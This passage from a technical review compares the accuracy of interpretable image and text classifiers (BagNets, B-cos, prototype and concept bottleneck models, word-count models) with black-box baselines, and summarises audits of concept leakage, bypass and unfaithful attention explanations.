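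ImageNet, the usual test for such models, has 1,000 categories. Using patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of the photograph, the BagNet had the correct category among its top five guesses 87.6% of the time. A standard ResNet-50 scores about 93% by the same measure. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, the BagNet did about as well as AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning popular.

A BagNet adds up separate pieces of evidence, as the additive model did on the two-pixel image, so it can't check whether two distant patches match. Its fairly small loss of accuracy suggests that ImageNet's categories rarely depend on such comparisons. Other tasks do, such as the one AsymMirai performs: it scores cancer risk by how much the left breast differs from the right, which no sum of evidence from small patches could measure.

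B-cos networks divide the score among individual pixels. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs x by weights w, which gives ‖w‖‖x‖cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two lists of numbers. *B-cos Networks* (2022) raises the cosine to a power B. *COMIX* (2025), which builds on these networks, gives the formula, here written with absolute value bars so that it works for any B:

‖w‖ ‖x‖ |cos θ|ᴮ · sign(cos θ)

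With B = 2, a cosine of 0.9 becomes 0.81 and a cosine of 0.3 becomes 0.09. Only inputs that closely resemble the weights produce a large output, so training pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the images.

The formula is equal to |cos θ|ᴮ⁻¹ (w · x), which is an ordinary linear layer multiplied by a factor that depends on the input. A stack of such layers is therefore a product of matrices, and the whole network computes

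output = W(x) x

for some matrix W(x) that depends on the image. Pixel i contributes Wₖᵢ(x) xᵢ to the score for class k, and the contributions add up to exactly that score.

The attributions are exact only for the image as it stands, because W changes when the image does. Suppose a single unit has B = 2, weights (0.6, 0.8) and two pixels with values (3, 4). The cosine is 1, the output is 5, and the pixels contribute 1.8 and 3.2. Setting the second pixel to 0 lowers the cosine to 0.6 and the output to 1.08, a drop of 3.92 compared with the pixel's contribution of 3.2. Under the Guide Labs definition of faithfulness, which compares predicted and observed changes, the attribution is off by 0.72.

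Exactness isn't unique to B-cos networks. With B = 1, the networks in *B-cos Networks* are piecewise linear and also have an exact matrix for each image. Increasing B changes how closely the matrix resembles the image. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the paper reports notably closer alignment at B = 2.5 than at B = 1.

### Prototype networks and their backbones

Chen and colleagues reported that ProtoPNet was about as accurate as the same network without prototypes, and that several ProtoPNets combined could rival some of the best deep models. Carretero and colleagues' comparison is less favourable. Their black box is ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional network that they trained on each of five collections of photographs. They list eight earlier prototype models beside it, along with their own model, OPAL. These are some of the results, as percentages of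 test photographs classified correctly:

| Model | Birds | Cars | Pets | Dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny (black box) | 84.2 | 87.8 | 91.0 | 85.3 | 95.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 79.2 | 86.1 | 80.9 | 77.4 | 92.1 |
| TesNet | 84.6 | 92.6 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 83.4 |
| PIP-Net | 84.3 | 88.2 | 92.0 | 80.8 | 91.8 |
| OPAL | 85.6 | 90.3 | 92.8 | 86.9 | 96.1 |

ProtoPNet trailed the black box by 5.0 points on birds and 10.1 on pets. Some of its successors caught up on birds and cars, but all eight earlier models trailed on flowers and on dogs, where the gap was at least 4.5 points. Researchers have mostly developed prototype networks on birds and cars, which may explain why the networks compare better on those images.

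OPAL beat the black box on all five collections. It isn't quite a prototype network in ProtoPNet's sense, because its "prototypes" are fixed output channels, five for each class, rather than patches from training images. At each location in the grid, all the channels compete for shares of a total of 1. The model keeps each channel's largest share, wherever in the photograph it occurs, and scales the list of these shares to length 1. It then scores class c by

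score = −‖z − a‖

where z is the list and a is a fixed list for class c, with equal positive numbers in that class's five places and zeros elsewhere. A user can see which region supplied each number in z, but the model never compares the region with a stored example.

Carretero and colleagues also added OPAL to nine convolutional networks and compared each with its plain version. OPAL matched or beat the plain network in 39 of 45 comparisons, gained 2.94 points on average and never lost more than 1.0 point.

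However, the plain networks look weaker than they should. They all used the same training recipe, and ConvNeXt-Base scored 82.1% on birds, below the 84.2% of the much smaller ConvNeXt-Tiny. The 12-point gain on cars came with ResNet-50, whose plain version scored only 71.9%. A stricter comparison is between the best plain network and the best OPAL network for each collection. OPAL then leads by 2.7 points on birds, 3.6 on cars, 1.9 on pets and 1.3 on dogs, and trails by 0.6 on flowers.

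Most of OPAL's gain comes from its fixed lists for the classes, not from its interpretable parts. In one experiment, Carretero and colleagues kept the lists but removed both the competition between channels and the step that ties each number to one region. ConvNeXt-Tiny still improved by an average of 1.28 points across the five collections, compared with 1.56 for the full model. A black box could use the fixed lists too, and OPAL would lead it by only about 0.3 points. The result is still encouraging for interpretable models because tying the evidence to particular regions didn't reduce accuracy, but it isn't evidence that interpretability made the network better.

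Accuracy differences of a few tenths of a percentage point are hard to distinguish from chance. CUB has about 5,800 test photographs, so an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of roughly half a percentage point.

### Concept models and linear probes

Tapli and colleagues' 12-point loss comes from a concept model built on ResNet-50. They take concept scores from SAIL, a network that matches images with text as CLIP does, and train a small non-linear network to predict those scores from ResNet-50's output. The non-linearity keeps the model from reducing to a linear probe. A final linear layer predicts the label from the concept scores. They train this layer partly to reproduce the outputs of a linear probe, a technique called *distillation*.

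On ImageNet100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet, the model scored 82.27% without distillation and 85.47% with it, while the linear probe scored 91.30%. On Places365, a dataset of 365 scene types, distillation raised the model's accuracy from 33.64% to 35.44%, but the probe scored 47.33%. Tapli and colleagues say that distilled models still need checking for leakage, since the extra accuracy may come from information other than what the concepts name.

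With different components, the accuracy gap on ImageNet100 nearly disappears. Tapli and colleagues tried four backbones and four sources of concept scores, including SAIL and SigLIP, another network that matches images with texts. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the gap to the linear probe in brackets. The table's SAIL figure for ResNet-50 differs slightly from the one above.

| Backbone | Linear probe | Concept model with SAIL | Concept model with SigLIP |
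|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.30 | 85.56 (−5.74) | 90.12 (−1.18) |
| DINOv2 | 92.72 | 89.28 (−3.44) | 91.74 (−0.98) |
| Franca | 94.10 | 88.40 (−5.70) | 93.68 (−0.42) |
| Perception Encoder | 96.56 | 93.56 (−3.00) | 96.14 (−0.42) |

Tapli and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more than the source of the concept scores. This is true of accuracy, but the gap between the concept model and the black-box probe depends more on the source of the scores. Switching from SAIL to SigLIP on ResNet-50 cuts the gap from 5.74 points to 1.18. Switching from ResNet-50 to Franca while keeping SAIL makes the concept model almost three points more accurate, but the probe improves by about as much, so the gap hardly changes.

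Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, get their concepts from the backbone itself. They find recurring patterns in CLIP's numbers for images, have AI models name the patterns, and keep a set of names that together can reconstruct the images' numbers. The model then approximates each image as a weighted sum of the lists for a few of those names:

I(x) ≈ Σⱼ wⱼ T(j)

The weights wⱼ are the concept scores. The model discards what the sum doesn't capture and passes the rest to a linear classifier. With a large CLIP backbone, ViT-L/14, its accuracy averaged 86.97% over eleven datasets, compared with 87.38% for a linear probe. On the full ImageNet, it reached 84.48%, slightly above the probe's 83.90%.

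Gong and colleagues also tested a smaller CLIP backbone. A linear probe identifies 72.14% of the birds in CUB with the smaller backbone and 84.54% with the larger one. The concept model's accuracy is within 0.3 points of the probe's on either backbone, so the choice of backbone affects accuracy on this task far more than adding the concepts does.

### Classes and concepts

Concept models lose more accuracy when the differences between classes are hard to put into words. Res-CBM, an earlier concept model that Gong and colleagues include in their comparison, trailed the linear probe by 0.33 points on CIFAR-10, whose ten categories include cats and trucks. It trailed by 9.36 points on a collection of aircraft, where the task is to name the exact variant. Gong and colleagues' own model showed the same pattern with smaller gaps, of 0.05 and 1.08 points. Concepts such as "wings" and "wheels" help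 a lot in telling aeroplanes from trucks, but they don't help tell a Boeing 737-700 from a 737-800, which differ mainly in length.

The number of classes seems to matter less on its own. Gong and colleagues' model beat the probe on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but lost to it on the aircraft dataset, which has 100. Still, more classes generally require more concepts. Ten yes-or-no concepts can distinguish at most 1,024 classes, and only if every combination of answers identifies a different class.

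The number of concepts also affects how readable the model is, since few people would check a list of 10,000. Jiang and colleagues limit their model to about as many concepts as there are classes. To make up for the short list, they score each concept separately for each class, so the model measures how well an image matches "cardinal, orange beak" instead of just "orange beak". This raises accuracy, but the score may partly reflect whether the bird looks like a cardinal. Across six datasets, the model came within 3.45 points of a linear probe on average, and within 2.44 points of a black box that learns extra inputs for CLIP's text encoder.

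Jiang and colleagues also measured how one constraint affects accuracy and interpretability. A language model is used to select which concepts could apply to each class, and the classifier may not count an inapplicable concept in a class's favour. Removing this rule raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 categories, from 74.63% to 76.95%, but lowered the interpretability score from 79.30% to 39.60%. That score depends on whether another language model rates the concepts as true of the class and sufficient to identify it, so it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. On flowers and pets, the rule lowered accuracy by at most about 0.3 points and improved the interpretability score by at least 29 points.

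A short, carefully chosen list of concepts can do better. In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) start with thousands of unnamed patterns from a frozen backbone and train a black box on the same backbone as a teacher. They then add concepts one at a time. In each round, they fit the teacher's outputs as closely as the current concepts allow, find the images with the largest errors, and identify regions that the teacher used but the concept model did not. From those regions, they add the concept that best accounts for the remaining error. On a dataset with ten easily distinguished categories, one round added a toothed-chain concept that helped identify chainsaws.

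Across six image datasets, AnyBottle used an average of 145 concepts and trailed its teacher by 0.4 points of accuracy. With randomly selected concepts, it used an average of 231 and trailed by 2.1 points. It can also stop early on easy images. It needed only two concepts to identify a gorilla in one photograph with 90% confidence, but 14 to identify a polar bear with 95% confidence. None of the datasets has more than 102 classes, and five have 20 or fewer, so the result may not hold for a task with many more classes, like ImageNet.

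### Equal to which black box?

Comparing a concept model with a linear probe on the same frozen backbone isolates the accuracy lost by using concepts. AnyBottle's teacher is a slightly stronger baseline of this kind, with two layers instead of one. Gong and colleagues describe their linear probe as an "end-to-end model", but its backbone is frozen too. Someone who didn't need concepts could also train the backbone on the task, which might produce a more accurate black box than either study used.

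Carretero and colleagues train their black boxes in full. In principle, this makes the baseline harder to beat, but the odd results for the larger networks show that a fully trained network can be a weak baseline if the training recipe doesn't suit it.

A hospital that wants the most accurate diagnosis has no reason to restrict itself to one backbone, so it needs to compare a concept model with the best model available. On ImageNet100, Tapli and colleagues' concept model with ResNet-50 and SigLIP is 1.18 points behind its own linear probe. It is 6.44 points behind the probe on the Perception Encoder and makes nearly three times as many mistakes as that probe. The hospital could instead put the concept model on the Perception Encoder, where it trails the probe by 0.42 points. That is possible only if the best backbone is open to researchers, because this kind of concept model needs the backbone's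 internal representations as well as its outputs.

The strongest general-purpose systems for images are now multimodal language models, which answer questions about a photograph in words. Gong and colleagues compare their concept model with CLIP, an older model related to these systems, used without any training on the task. The concept model averages 69.73% accuracy and CLIP averages 69.69%, so using concepts does not reduce accuracy in this comparison, but a linear probe on the same CLIP backbone scores 87.38%.

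In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) build an interpretable image classifier that relies on captions. Qwen3-VL, a multimodal language model, writes several captions for each photograph, and a filter removes the names of classes and broader groups. A text classifier then predicts the class from the captions alone. Users can read everything the classifier receives, but the caption writer and the classifier are both black boxes. The system reached 73.90% accuracy on ImageNet and 76.92% on CUB. The paper lists other concept models at up to 83.67% and 86.73% on the same datasets, but those figures come from papers that used different backbones.

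They don't report how often Qwen3-VL would be right if it named the class itself. Tapli, Gong, Stammer and Carretero and their colleagues don't test a multimodal language model as a classifier either. Their results show that an interpretable model can equal a black box built on the same backbone, and sometimes a better one, but not how it would compare with a current multimodal model on the same photographs.

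## Audits of what interpretable image models actually use

A concept bottleneck model that matches a black box's accuracy has an advantage only if that accuracy comes from the concepts it displays. This can fail in two ways. In a *bypass*, the prediction depends on numbers inside the model that the displayed concept scores leave out. In *leakage*, the prediction comes from the scores, but the scores carry information about the label that the concepts don't name.

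A model's concept scores can leak information beyond whether a concept is present. Suppose two species both have red breasts, and a model scores "red breast" at 0.97 for one and 0.91 for the other. A user reads both scores as "yes", but the label predictor can use the difference to tell the species apart. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) defines two measures of leakage, one for information about the label and one for information about other concepts. Both use mutual information, I(A; B), which is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) states the condition for leakage about the label as I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where Ĉ is the model's representation of a concept, C is the concept's true value and Y is the label. The example meets this condition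 because the scores differ between the species even though the true value is "yes" for both.

Both failures also make it harder to correct a model. Concept models are supposed to let a person fix a wrong score and get a better prediction. If the score for "curved beak" tracks the overall look of a species, the label predictor has learned to use it as evidence about the species. A birdwatcher who changes the score after inspecting the beak means only to describe the beak, but the predictor still uses the score as evidence about the species' overall look.

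### How much the bird labels can explain

Saralajew and colleagues give the most detailed audit of these failures in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. Most researchers train on CUB's species-level labels, which are set by majority vote and are the same for every photograph of a species. The original labels record what one person saw in each photograph. The two sets agree on only about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. Concept models still reach about 95% accuracy on the species-level labels, so they can't be reporting only what each photograph shows. A model could get all of these labels right by recognising the species and looking up its concepts in a table.

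Saralajew and colleagues then estimated how well anyone could identify the species from the concepts alone. They trained classifiers on only the per-image concept labels, without the images. The best classifier, a small neural network, was right 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Widely used concept models have reported accuracies above 70%.

The extra accuracy may still be legitimate despite this comparison. Only one online worker labelled each photograph, and some workers marked body and tail concepts when only the head was visible. Yes-or-no labels also discard detail that a model may fairly use, since two "brown" wings can be different browns. The audit therefore treats 37% as the middle of a rough range, not a ceiling.

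Saralajew and colleagues tested whether a concept embedding model bypasses the concept scores it displays. This kind of model represents each concept with a list of numbers and displays a single score for it, but predicts the label from the lists. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict the species from the displayed scores alone. With species-level labels, the probe reached 69.7% accuracy and the model 76.9%. With per-image labels, the probe reached 52.2% and the model 67.5%. A linear probe on the hidden lists reached 68.6% in that setting, so linear probes can recover the missing information when they have access to it. With per-image labels, about 15 points of the model's accuracy therefore depended on numbers it does not display to users.

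An ordinary concept bottleneck model had smaller gaps, of 3.6 points and 1.0 point. Its label predictor receives only the concept scores, so these gaps probably come from differences in how the probe and the predictor were trained.

Rounding each concept score to "present" or "absent" is a common remedy for leakage because it removes the decimals. When the embedding model had trained on per-image labels, rounding lowered the probe's accuracy from 52.2% to 38.8%. With species-level labels, accuracy fell only from 69.7% to 69.5%. If a model predicts the species first and derives the concepts from it, 112 binary values are more than enough to identify one of 200 species.

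### Small patches and blurred wings

Saralajew and colleagues next tested how species information gets into the scores. They built models that score each concept at every location in the photograph and keep the highest score. They trained these models only on the concept labels, froze them, and fitted a linear probe to predict the species from the scores. The scores are the probe's only input, so it cannot bypass them, and its accuracy measures how much they reveal about the species. One version used an ordinary ResNet-50, whose features can draw on most or all of the photograph, while the others used BagNets, whose features each depend on only a small square patch.

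| What each feature can see | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy from the scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 15.9 |

Replacing ResNet-50 with a BagNet that sees 33-pixel patches lowered concept accuracy by about 5 points and species accuracy by about 29. Most of the species information in the ResNet-50 scores therefore seems to have come from outside the patch needed to recognize a concept such as "orange beak". Some of that information was surely legitimate, because a small patch can't show the shape of a whole bird or a pattern that runs across the wing. BagNets differ from ResNet-50 in more than patch size, and the experiment didn't try every combination of settings, so Saralajew and colleagues don't claim to have measured exactly how much each cause contributes.

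They also note that 43% is close to the 37.5% that the concept labels alone support. The match is weaker than it looks, because the 43% comes from a model trained on species-level labels and the 37.5% comes from per-image labels. When the 33-pixel model was trained on per-image labels, its scores supported only 25.2%.

Training on the species as well as the concepts puts species information back into the concept scores. In the 33-pixel model, this raised accuracy at identifying bird species from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

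A concept score can also change for reasons unrelated to how well the image matches the concept. A standard concept score, like the output of any ordinary layer, equals ‖w‖ ‖g‖ cos θ, where g is the image's list of numbers, w is the concept's list of weights, and θ is the angle between them. Only θ measures how well the two lists match. Saralajew and colleagues attribute 99.7% of the variation in a standard model's scores to the lengths ‖w‖ and ‖g‖. Fixing both lengths kept concept accuracy at about 82% but lowered species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%.

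Small patches make it possible to check where each score comes from. In the 33-pixel model trained on species-level labels, the highest-scoring patch was within about 34 pixels of the correct part 80% of the time for head concepts, 18% for body concepts and 1% for tail concepts. The model was often using the head to predict the colour of the belly, which works because heads identify species well and every bird of a species has the same labels. Per-image labels reduced the problem, raising the rate to 46% for bodies but only 8% for tails, while the rate for heads fell to 59%.

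Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept describes, such as the wing for "yellow wing", and checked whether the concept's score fell. In the concept embedding model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, the score fell by an average of 0.034. Blurring a random area lowered it half as much. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the model could change its answer while the concept's score barely moved. Some of the changed predictions may be reactions to the blur itself, which makes the photograph unusual, but that wouldn't explain why the scores stayed almost the same.

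The 33-pixel model's scores, which run from −1 to 1, did fall, by 0.437 on average. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring another part lowered that part's scores by only 0.135. This again suggests that the model was using the head to score other concepts. The two models used different backbones, cropping and scales, so the sizes of their drops can't be compared directly.

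The audit covers one dataset and didn't test corrections by users, but its blurring result agrees with earlier work it cites. Jeon and colleagues found in 2025 that concept scores in another type of model kept 87–90% of their value after the concept's region was deleted.

### Random words as concepts

The bird concepts at least describe birds, but Tapli and colleagues got more than 85% accuracy on ImageNet100 with meaningless random strings such as "yeoxs". Terms from a Wikipedia page on Roman law, such as "jurisprudentes", also passed 85%.

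This is possible because a linear concept layer followed by a linear classifier is equivalent to a linear probe. If x is the backbone's list of numbers, W_c the weights of the concept layer and W_f those of the classifier, the model computes

ŷ = W_f (W_c x) = (W_f W_c) x

If W_c is invertible, choosing W_f = W W_c⁻¹ reproduces a probe with any weights W, whatever the concepts are called.

For example, suppose the backbone produces two numbers, and a linear probe scores "dog" as 3x₁ + x₂. Define "yeoxs" as x₁ + x₂ and "jurisprudentes" as x₁ − x₂. Giving the first a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 1 produces

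2(x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂

This is exactly the probe's score. The model's explanation would be that the photograph shows a dog because it is high in yeoxs. The arithmetic is right, but the user learns nothing from the explanation.

Tapli and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by putting a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, inside the concept layer:

c = W₂ max(0, W₁ x)

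Irrelevant concepts then made the model about 25 points less accurate on ImageNet100 than relevant ones, and its accuracy varied more from run to run. But since the model reached about 85% accuracy with relevant concepts, it must still have reached roughly 60% with irrelevant ones, compared with 1% for guessing.

The algebra suggests why so much accuracy survived. The final classifier still multiplies the concept scores by fixed weights, so

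ŷ = (W_f W₂) max(0, W₁ x)

and two of the three sets of weights still merge into one. The model is a linear classifier on the hidden numbers max(0, W₁ x). Training shaped those numbers to predict the concepts, which is how the concept list affects accuracy, but nothing forces the classifier to use them in a way that fits the concepts' names.

Tapli and colleagues also propose a check to run before training. For each image, it uses entropy to measure how evenly an image-text network's concept scores are spread over the 100 highest-scoring concepts. A perfectly even spread has an entropy of 4.61, and a good concept list should give a lower value because only a few concepts apply to each image. On ImageNet100, relevant concepts scored 3.66, Roman law 4.50 and random strings 4.57. On the bird photographs, the human-written bird attributes scored 4.31 and Roman law 4.49. The network's scores for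 bird attributes were apparently only slightly more informative about the birds than its scores for legal vocabulary.

### Concepts added to a finished network

Many recent concept models add a concept layer and a new classifier to a frozen network. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concept layer with random numbers. On CIFAR-100, accuracy approached that of the original network as the number of random "concepts" grew, and models with real concepts were only slightly more accurate than random ones of the same size.

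Their theory shows that the problem extends beyond purely linear models. Suppose the network has many more than m numbers, but they vary in only m independent directions. Then m random measurements are generally enough to reconstruct them all. Squashing each measurement with an S-shaped curve doesn't prevent this, because a flexible enough classifier can undo the curve, rebuild the original numbers, and classify them as the black box did.

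A trained classifier can compensate for meaningless concept scores, so Schmalwasser and colleagues compared it with one that can't. They used Elements, a set of artificial pictures of objects such as a red striped square. The correct concepts for each picture are known, and so is the rule that turns them into one of 36 classes. They gave each model's concept scores to both a trained classifier and an "oracle" that applies this rule. If the scores measure the concepts they are named after, both should do well.

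| How the concept layer learned its concepts | Trained classifier (%) | Correct rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures from the task, with true labels | 100 | 100 |
| Visually different pictures, with true labels | 100 | 21 |
| Pictures from the task, labelled by CLIP | 99 | 54 |
| Pictures from the task, labelled by Grounding DINO | 100 | 4 |

Grounding DINO is a network that finds objects matching a written description. The correct rule, applied to concept scores trained on Grounding DINO's labels, did little better than guessing (about 3%), although the trained classifier was nearly perfect. The scores were right about individual concepts 85% of the time, but most concepts are absent from any one picture, so a model can do well by usually answering "absent".

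Schmalwasser and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. The first is that a concept can look different in the pictures used to teach it than in the pictures the model is applied to. They estimate this difference by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If its error rate is e, their measure is 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 when the sets are indistinguishable and 2 when the classifier is always right. Across the artificial datasets, this measure correlated with the loss of concept accuracy at above 0.9. A hospital could compute it without labelling any concepts in its own scans.

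The second cause is systematic mistakes in the labels. When a quarter of the true labels were flipped at random, the correct rule still scored 98%, because random mistakes cancel out over many pictures. Systematic mistakes don't cancel out, so if the labelling network labels every picture containing water as "boat", the concept layer will learn to identify water as a boat.

The 4% figure is not an estimate for real photographs, because Grounding DINO learned from natural images and had trouble with geometric shapes on a white background. Schmalwasser and colleagues also use "faithful" to mean that scores match the true concepts, not that they describe what the model used. Still, the result shows that a model can be highly accurate even when its concept scores are almost meaningless.

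### Prototypes

Prototype networks have a similar weakness. When a network matches part of a photograph to part of a training image, the user assumes that a person would also see the resemblance. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, using ProtoPNet and the CUB bird dataset.

In their first experiment, they added noise to photographs that the network classified correctly, changing each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255, which is too faint for people to notice. They designed the noise to make a prototype match the wrong place, such as a head prototype matching the bird's stomach. The attack counted as a success if it moved the best match of at least one of the photograph's top five prototypes. It succeeded on 99.5% of 200 photographs for one network and 93.0% for another. In the examples they show, the network still named the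 right species.

Black boxes are just as easy to fool with crafted noise, and Hoffmann and colleagues say the result isn't very surprising. Their second experiment, which involved no attacker, saved the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEGs. A real dataset might contain such a mix if its images came from different sources. The network was right 80.2% of the time on test photographs compressed the same way, and 44.8% of the time on the originals. It had learned to use compression as a clue to the species, but its explanations still showed matching heads and wings. A similar network in a hospital might rely on which scanner made an image but display patches of tissue as its reasons.

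The fixes for the two problems affected accuracy very differently. Training on deliberately perturbed images reduced the first attack's success rate from 99.5% to 34.0%, but accuracy on normal photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3%. Compressing randomly chosen training photographs of every species made the prototype matches much more stable, though not completely stable, and accuracy on the original photographs was 76.3%.

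Someone with full access to a trained network can also change what it displays. The attack in *Birds look like cars* (2025) targets the stage of training that replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image. At that stage, the attacker fine-tunes the network with images they choose, so that its prototypes become uninformative. A regulator would therefore have to check how the prototypes were made, even if the network does compare images with them.

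Even without an attack, a similarity score is ambiguous. *This looks like what?* points out that users can't tell from a high score whether the colour matched, or the shape, or both. Asking a vision-language model to describe the match would only reveal what that second model detects. One faithful way to find out which feature matched is to change the colour and check whether the prototype still matches. A user of an interpretable network may therefore need the same sort of experiment as a user of a black box.

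### Whether leakage is always harmful

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the usual aim of removing all leakage is a mistake, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If a list for classifying animals leaves out scales, no model that relies strictly on the list will be good at recognising reptiles. The choice is then between an inaccurate model and one that gets some information from outside the list.

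He calls leakage *benign* if the extra information covers what the concepts leave out, and if information about each concept stays in the part of the model that changes when a user corrects that concept. To encourage benign leakage, he adds a term to the training objective that penalizes errors on the label when every concept score is replaced with its true value. The classifier then learns to use the corrected scores and to rely on the extra information for the rest.

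He tested this on CUB with only 22 concepts. A model restricted to those concepts was right 47.61% of the time, compared with 73.31% for a leaky model that also had 500 unnamed numbers. The two had nearly the same accuracy on the concepts. Correcting the leaky model's concepts improved its predictions, but only when it was trained with the extra term. On average, 4.31 of the five concepts it weighted most for each species matched the restricted model's, compared with 4.45 between two training runs of the restricted model and 2.01 for a leaky model trained without the extra term.

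This is good evidence that corrections can work despite leakage. The comparison of weights is weaker evidence that the model is readable. Five large weights can match even when hundreds of small ones have a larger combined effect, and the 26-point gain must come from information that the 22 concepts don't name.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions when its concepts are incomplete. But if a model predicts only from its 22 concept scores, those scores fully determine its prediction. They aren't enough to identify the true species, which is why the model is often wrong. He also sets aside the worry that leaked information includes shortcuts, because all deep networks can learn them. But finding shortcuts is one of the main reasons a hospital would want a readable model. If a chest X-ray network had 500 unnamed numbers, one of them could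 track the word "portable", and the displayed concepts wouldn't show it.

Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be benign, and they regard CUB as a case where the concept list is incomplete. They want researchers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

### Accuracy when the constraint holds

Some newer designs try to reduce leakage without losing accuracy. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) add a penalty on I(X; C), the amount of information the concept scores keep about the image, while still rewarding scores that predict the label. They report less leakage and more reliable corrections. On CUB, the penalty raised the accuracy of one common type of concept model from 70.8% to 72.7%. Their best model reached 77.8%, compared with 91.9% for a black box trained only to predict the species.

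The gap was much smaller on the other two datasets. On AwA2, a collection of animal photographs, the best penalised model scored 88.6% and the black box 89.3%. On aPY, the penalty raised one model from 79.7% to 86.0%, compared with 86.6% for the black box. Even with reduced leakage, though, the penalised models on CUB presumably still infer hidden attributes from the species. They predict about 95% of the concepts correctly, well above the 82% agreement between the species-level and per-image labels.

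These results change how to read the accuracy comparisons on images, because the accuracy gap can reopen when researchers make predictions depend more on the displayed concepts. It reopened by 29 points when Saralajew's group restricted features to small patches, and by 26 points when Espinosa Zarlenga's model had to predict without its unnamed numbers. Both figures are for CUB, where the concept labels are poor. Better per-image labels and longer concept lists might recover part of the loss. But Stammer and colleagues warn that a predictor can rely on even a well-named concept for the wrong reason, and they recommend that a person check the names.

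The audits count more against some constrained models than others. A BagNet's explanation is only that its score is the average of the evidence from its patches, which is true by construction, and it includes no concept names that could be wrong. Explanations from concept models and prototype networks also include what the evidence means, which can be wrong. If a hospital accepts leakage to keep such a model accurate, it can no longer assume that the model used the displayed reasons and would have to test them, as it would with a black box.

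## Accuracy comparisons on text

Single words carry more meaning than single pixels, so a readable text classifier can work without a backbone. The simplest kind is a word-count model. It counts how often each word occurs, multiplies each count by a learned weight, and adds up the results:

score = b + Σᵥ wᵥ · nᵥ

Here nᵥ is the number of times word v occurs, wᵥ is its weight and b is a constant. The weights are the whole model, so anyone can redo the sum by hand.

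Word-count models are often nearly as accurate as a transformer, the kind of deep network behind most current language models, when the label depends on what a text is about. A news story that mentions a striker, a penalty and a league is about sport, in whatever order the words appear. If one word misleads, the other topical words usually outweigh it. Word-count models fall further behind when the label depends on how the words combine, as in answering a question about a passage or solving an arithmetic problem.

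### Negation, order and context

Suppose a classifier of film reviews has to label "good" and "not bad" as positive, and "bad" and "not good" as negative. Let g, d and n be the weights of "good", "bad" and "not", and let t be the cut-off. The model needs

g > t and g + n ≤ t, so n must be negative, and

d ≤ t and d + n > t, so n must be positive.

No value of n satisfies both, just as no additive model could label every two-pixel image correctly. The usual solution is to count pairs of neighbouring words as well, so that "not good" gets its own weight. This fixes the four short phrases and keeps the model readable. But a vocabulary of 30,000 words has 900 million ordered pairs, most of which never occur in the training data. Negation can also affect words that are not next to it. In "no evidence, in any of the eleven sections examined, of malignant cells", the word "malignant" comes ten words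 after "no".

Word order causes a similar problem. "The infection caused the fever" and "the fever caused the infection" contain the same words, so a word-count model gives them the same score whatever its weights are. Context can also change what a word implies. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. No fixed weight for "small" helps with such sentences in general, because the word alone isn't evidence for either answer.

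A transformer represents each word with numbers that depend on the other words, so "good" gets different numbers after "not". This mixing makes the model more accurate but hard to interpret. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) sorts attempts to build interpretable language models into five families, including models with named concepts and models with sparse internal structure. All of them have to keep enough of the mixing to stay accurate.

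### Reading attention weights

Attention is the step that does the mixing. For each word i, it computes positive weights aᵢⱼ that add up to 1, and then the sum

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where vⱼ is a list of numbers derived from word j. Treating these weights as an explanation costs no accuracy, because every transformer already computes them.

Even in the first layer, before any words have been mixed, a word with a large attention weight can contribute little. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 5 contributes one of length 1. The weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a word counted for or against a label.

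Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) compared attention with five post-hoc methods in *B-cos LM*. They trained BERT, a fairly small transformer from 2018, to sort news by topic (AG News), judge film reviews (IMDB) and detect hate speech (HateXplain). They then masked the words that each method ranked highest and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell, averaging over cut-offs from 10% to 90% of the words. A faithful ranking should produce a large fall. Depending on the task, the probability fell by 24 to 28 points with attention and by 45 to 58 points with the best post-hoc method for that task.

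They also ran a test that needs no masking. They joined passages from different classes into one text and checked whether the evidence for each class came from that class's own passage. Attention scored exactly 50% on all three tasks. It always does with two passages, because its weights are the same whichever class one asks about. For example, if the sports passage gets 70% of the attention, the business passage gets 30%, and the average is 50%.

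### Selecting a passage and predicting from it

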